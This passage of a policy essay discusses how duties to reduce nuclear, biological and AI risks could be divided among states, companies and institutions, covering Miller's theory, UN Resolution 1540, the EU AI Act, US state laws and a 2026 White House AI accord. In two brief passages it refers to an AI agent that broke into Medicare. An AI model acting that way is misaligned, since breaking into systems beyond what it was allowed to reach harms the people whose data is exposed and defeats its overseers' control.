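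Negotiators can give groups of states different duties without blaming any of them, as they did in the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. Argentina and others still resented the NPT's categories. The risk that states will walk out is therefore a good reason not to open negotiations with an accusation, but a much weaker reason not to assign tasks.

### Whose humanity?

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the word "humanity" blurs responsibility and also hides who holds power. They argue that people who study existential risk speak for humanity as a whole while serving the interests of "elites who are also contributing to existential risk". Most of these researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of the field's money comes from millionaires and billionaires. Cremer and Kemp say the field's most influential writers also hold values that few people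 share, including the view that permanent technological stagnation would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

The complaint about blame is easy to support. The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so a Bolivian farmer has good reason to object when told that humanity has put itself in danger. Similarly, when the chief executive of Anthropic signs an AI letter stating that "industry, government, and society at large" may need to buy time, one of the people creating the hurry is describing it as everybody's problem. Society at large didn't start the race, though he may be quite sincere and no company can end it alone.

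Cremer and Kemp's complaint about values is convincing for some dangers but not others. They accept that almost everyone would agree extinction is worth avoiding. A nuclear winter would be bad whatever one thinks of technology and whoever funds the research on it. But Ord's definition of existential risk also covers the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential", and people disagree about which futures are worth having. Some would see a permanent ban on genetic enhancement as destroying that potential, while others would see it as a success.

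These disagreements also affect the choice of remedy. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord regards AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe over delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. People would also disagree about Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance, which some would find attractive and others appalling. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, and a much wider range of people to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. This would make it more honest to say "we", but it would be slow, and they don't show that a citizens' assembly could restrain a government that believes it is losing a race.

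Replacing "humanity" with a precise list of who has which duties wouldn't remove the inequality either. The NPT specifies who must do what, and it gave five countries a privilege they still have. If the most capable actors get the most important tasks in AI, two governments and a few companies could decide how much risk everyone else must live with. Even if all five questions had clear answers, the Bolivian farmer would have had no say in them.

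## Who would have to do what?

In his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), the Oxford political philosopher David Miller proposed dividing humanity's duty to stop global warming in two stages. An international agreement first gives each state a target and a deadline. Each state then divides the cost among its own people and industries, for example by taxing power stations. If the agreement instead set a target for every individual, no agency could hold billions of people to it. The method should suit AI even better than climate change, because the second stage would involve a handful of companies rather than millions of drivers.

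Miller thinks such an agreement could work without a "global Leviathan" because states that regard their share as fair will mostly comply if they can see others complying, and trade penalties can deal with some of those that don't. This gives Harari's view a supporting reason it otherwise lacks, but Miller was writing about emissions, where states are much less tempted to cheat than they would be under a weapons ban.

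### Four grounds for a duty

Miller's wider theory, which he first set out in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), asks what connects somebody to a problem. Dzah, in a master's thesis on Miller, lists six such connections, which include having caused the harm, being able to put it right and having benefited from it. For dangerous technologies, four questions cover most of the ground: who causes the risk, who can reduce it, who profits, and who has agreed to do something. Agreement isn't on Miller's list, but it is the easiest of the four to prove. (A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models.)

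| Ground | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the risk | Nuclear-armed states, mainly Russia and the United States | Whoever makes or releases the pathogen | Frontier developers and the governments urging them on |
| Can reduce it | The same states | DNA firms, research funders, laboratories, governments | Developers, chip and cloud companies, the United States and China |
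| Profits | The same states and the allies they protect | Drug companies and patients | Shareholders, chip makers and users |
| Has agreed to something | Members of the NPT | Members of the BWC | Six companies, in a voluntary accord |

For nuclear weapons, the first two grounds assign the duty to the same governments. For pathogens they assign it to different parties, because nobody knows in advance who will release one, and that person may be beyond persuasion. The duty then falls on a DNA firm that has done nothing wrong but can refuse to fill that person's order. The two grounds also point to different parties for AI. ASML has never trained a dangerous model, but by withholding its chipmaking machines it could do more to slow the AI race than most governments could.

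According to Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller says that "there is no algorithm" for weighing these grounds and that we have to rely on our intuitions. In an earlier article, *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002), Brooks objected that those who caused a harm may escape if somebody else is better placed to repair it, and that nothing forces the responsible state to act. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, which can be partly met by separating acting from paying. For instance, ASML could stop selling to a developer that broke the rules, and the developers could compensate it for the lost sales.

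Brooks also argues that groups other than nations, such as churches and professions, can carry such responsibilities. Biologists, for example, took on a duty at Asilomar that no government had given them.

Governments will also disagree about what is fair. Miller observes that negotiators tend to choose whichever principle serves their interests. If a treaty capped the world's training compute and divided it equally per person, China would get about four times as much as the United States. The United States would presumably prefer to divide it by existing capacity. Miller favours *equal sacrifice*, under which every country that can lift its people out of poverty gives up the same amount of growth per head.

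That principle has an odd result for AI. Suppose an identical cap cost the United States $170 billion a year, or about $500 per person, and China $70 billion, or about $50 per person. To equalise the sacrifice, China would have to pay the United States about $123 billion a year or accept a tighter cap, which would lock in the American lead, and it would refuse to do either. Arguing over principles still has some use because, as Miller says, no country can openly propose to do nothing while everybody else does something.

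### Who controls what

The most useful lists of duties start from what each actor actually controls.

| Actor | What it controls | A duty it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Most nuclear warheads | Restore limits on deployed warheads and take missiles off high alert |
| Other nuclear-armed states | Their own arsenals | Announce missile tests and keep humans in charge of any launch |
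| DNA synthesis firms and makers of DNA-printing machines | The supply of custom DNA | Screen every order and every customer |
| Research funders | Grants | Refuse to pay for the most dangerous experiments, or for DNA from firms that don't screen |
| Scientific journals | Publication | Review dangerous methods before printing them |
| United States and China | National law and export licences | Agree on limits, make companies report accidents and pass the reports on |
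| Frontier developers | Training runs and model weights | Test models, guard the weights, report accidents and stop when a test goes badly |
| Chip designers and makers | The supply of advanced chips | Register chips, build in location checks and refuse unlawful buyers |
| Cloud companies | Rented computing power | Identify customers and report very large training runs |

Enemies can carry out some of these duties without trusting each other much. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the installations' locations every January since 1992.

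In biology, a duty on funders is more useful than a duty on journals because funders can step in earlier. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked Science and Nature to leave out the details, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and both journals published in 2012. By then one team had already presented its results at a conference. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects and could have refused before either virus existed. But a duty on funders can't reach a laboratory that funds its own work.

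Chip companies have recently begun to take on one of the duties in the table. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports. The software, which already covers more than 100,000 processors, lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. A verified AI treaty would need checks like these, among other things.

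### From the Security Council to a factory

The NPT and the BWC bind states, but most of the people in the table who print DNA or design chips work for companies. The best example of a global rule that reaches private parties is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the world learned how Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had sold nuclear technology through private firms.

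Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds every UN member because the Council used its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that adopting the resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty, and that it doesn't authorise force.

The Security Council ordered states not to help any *non-state actor* (a person or group acting without a state's lawful authority) to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also ordered them to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against anyone who tries, and to account for the materials for these weapons, guard them and control their export.

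The rule binds a company only once its national parliament passes a law. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. Under the act, a Malaysian firm that exports such parts without a permit commits a crime, even though Malaysia doesn't belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysian customs officers, prosecutors and judges enforce the act, so no UN official has to visit the factory.

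States report their progress to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The Council asked for first reports within six months. Most states missed that deadline, but nearly all have now reported at least once. The Council initially gave the committee a two-year mandate and has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2032. The committee compares each country's laws with a long checklist and helps match countries that need assistance with others that offer it.

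This system has serious gaps. The Council didn't define "appropriate" or "effective", and a government can report that it has a law without showing that anyone enforces it. The resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing, and Malaysia took six years to pass its act. Chatham House warned at the start that success would depend largely on the committee and on supporting states. The central ban concerns non-state actors, so it doesn't cover a government's own secret laboratory. The resolution also leaves existing treaties unchanged, so it gave the BWC no inspectors. Some objected in principle that fifteen governments had made law for 191, and that the five with vetoes had kept their own nuclear weapons.

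The same method could work for AI. The Council could order every state to license large training runs and to punish anyone who carries one out without a licence. If the United States and China had already agreed on a limit, the order would extend it to the rest of the world without waiting for nearly 200 ratifications. The two countries would still have to agree first, because each can veto the resolution.

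### Who is bound on AI in December 2026?

National and regional laws already bind frontier developers to some extent. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks, to document each model and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

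Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The duties apply to anyone who offers a model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. It is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the agent that broke into Medicare.

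California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

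California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every eleven minutes. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. Fines this small will hardly deter a company from something it badly wants to do, but bad publicity might deter it.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new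 version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. None of the four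 layers requires a company to hold back a model. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date.

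Breaking the accord carries no penalty in itself, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that a company that breaks its promises could face lawsuits for deceptive practices. The securities regulator might also act against a publicly traded company. Courts can also come to expect any careful company to meet voluntary standards, even if it never signed them. This enforcement is real but indirect, and it poses little risk to a company that makes few commitments.

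Two of the six have gone further. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could be more valuable than an annual audit because they may see a problem before the company decides how to describe it. Their value depends on whether they can publish their findings and whether the company can dismiss them. Companies can also withdraw their pledges at any time, and are most tempted to when a rival pulls ahead.

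Outsiders can't always find out what companies have promised or what rules they must follow, so voters can't always judge whether companies have complied. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department test models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models, but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers.

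### When the most able gain from delay

Those with the most power over AI also tend to profit most from having no limits on it. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, writes that a corporation may accept a small risk of human extinction for a very likely profit. Governments have a similar conflict of interest. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", the task force whose members met the companies about the safety accord, also has the job of keeping America in the lead.

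A Utah AI bill ran into this conflict. It would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason it died.

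*Coalitions of middle powers* are one proposed way around the problem. Countries with no frontier developers would lose less from strict limits, so they have less reason to wait. In November 2025 the G20 adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that called for AI to be "human-centered", though the United States stayed away. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* takes this as a sign that other countries will no longer wait for Washington, but concedes that such declarations are non-binding and often aspirational.

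Bayer argues that international bodies are effective only if they control a bottleneck. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, can make a website unreachable, and the International Monetary Fund can withhold a loan. She doubts that computing power, data or algorithms could be bottlenecks, since others can create, steal or copy them. She proposes a treaty organisation limited to preventing catastrophe, with governments and the big companies as members. That would bring in the people who can act, but it would also give them a say in how strict the rules are.

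She may be too pessimistic about computing power. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Together, the three countries could in principle stop the supply of advanced AI chips to both superpowers. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the three are very unlikely to try this against Washington. A coalition could more realistically copy the European Union and refuse to admit models to its market that no outsider has audited. That would work as long as losing those customers cost a developer more than the audit.

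The United States has much more leverage over the chip supply and is already using it. The Commerce Department's curb on remote access, announced just before the Shenzhen summit, requires overseas data centres to get a licence before leasing large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that such leasing supplies 24 percent of China's AI computing power. Companies already leasing to Chinese clients have until February to get a licence or drop those clients. The rule exempts some commercial uses, such as social media.

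Washington is using this power to win the race, and Mint expects that American companies may rent the freed-up chips. To support a shared rule, Washington would have to offer chips to any country that accepted inspections, as nuclear suppliers do with reactor fuel, and accept the same inspections itself. Lobbying can also change the policy. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Huang and his allies argue that export limits hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and they may be proved right over time.

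*Liability* would make companies pay for the harm they cause. It works well for moderate harms, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion, with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, so the company should hold the model back. But if the company is worth only $500 billion, its own expected loss is $5 billion, which leaves it an expected profit of $5 billion from releasing the model.

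The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts could add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The Medicare breach did little damage, so an ordinary lawsuit would recover little, but under Weil's rule OpenAI might owe much more if the same failure could have led to a disaster. Courts would have to estimate the size of disasters that didn't happen, which might be very hard. Governments could also require developers to carry insurance, though insurers couldn't cover the largest losses either.

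*Domestic political pressure* has the best recent record. Nvidia had long lobbied for light controls. In November 2026 Huang briefly lost his job in a scandal over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia announced its location checks the day before he was due to face questions from House committees, and said it supported writing the new leasing rule into law. Pressure changed the behaviour of one of the most powerful companies in the field within a month, although the complaint was about China getting chips, not safety.

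The midterm elections on 3 November could have a wider effect. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills or jobs, so the vote isn't a mandate for limits on superintelligence. House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly been lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority over the subject.

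Most of the leading AI developers are American, so American voters can put pressure on them. Those voters have no such influence over Chinese companies, and China's leaders don't have to win elections. A strict American law would therefore still need an agreement with China, or its opponents would say that it gave up America's lead.
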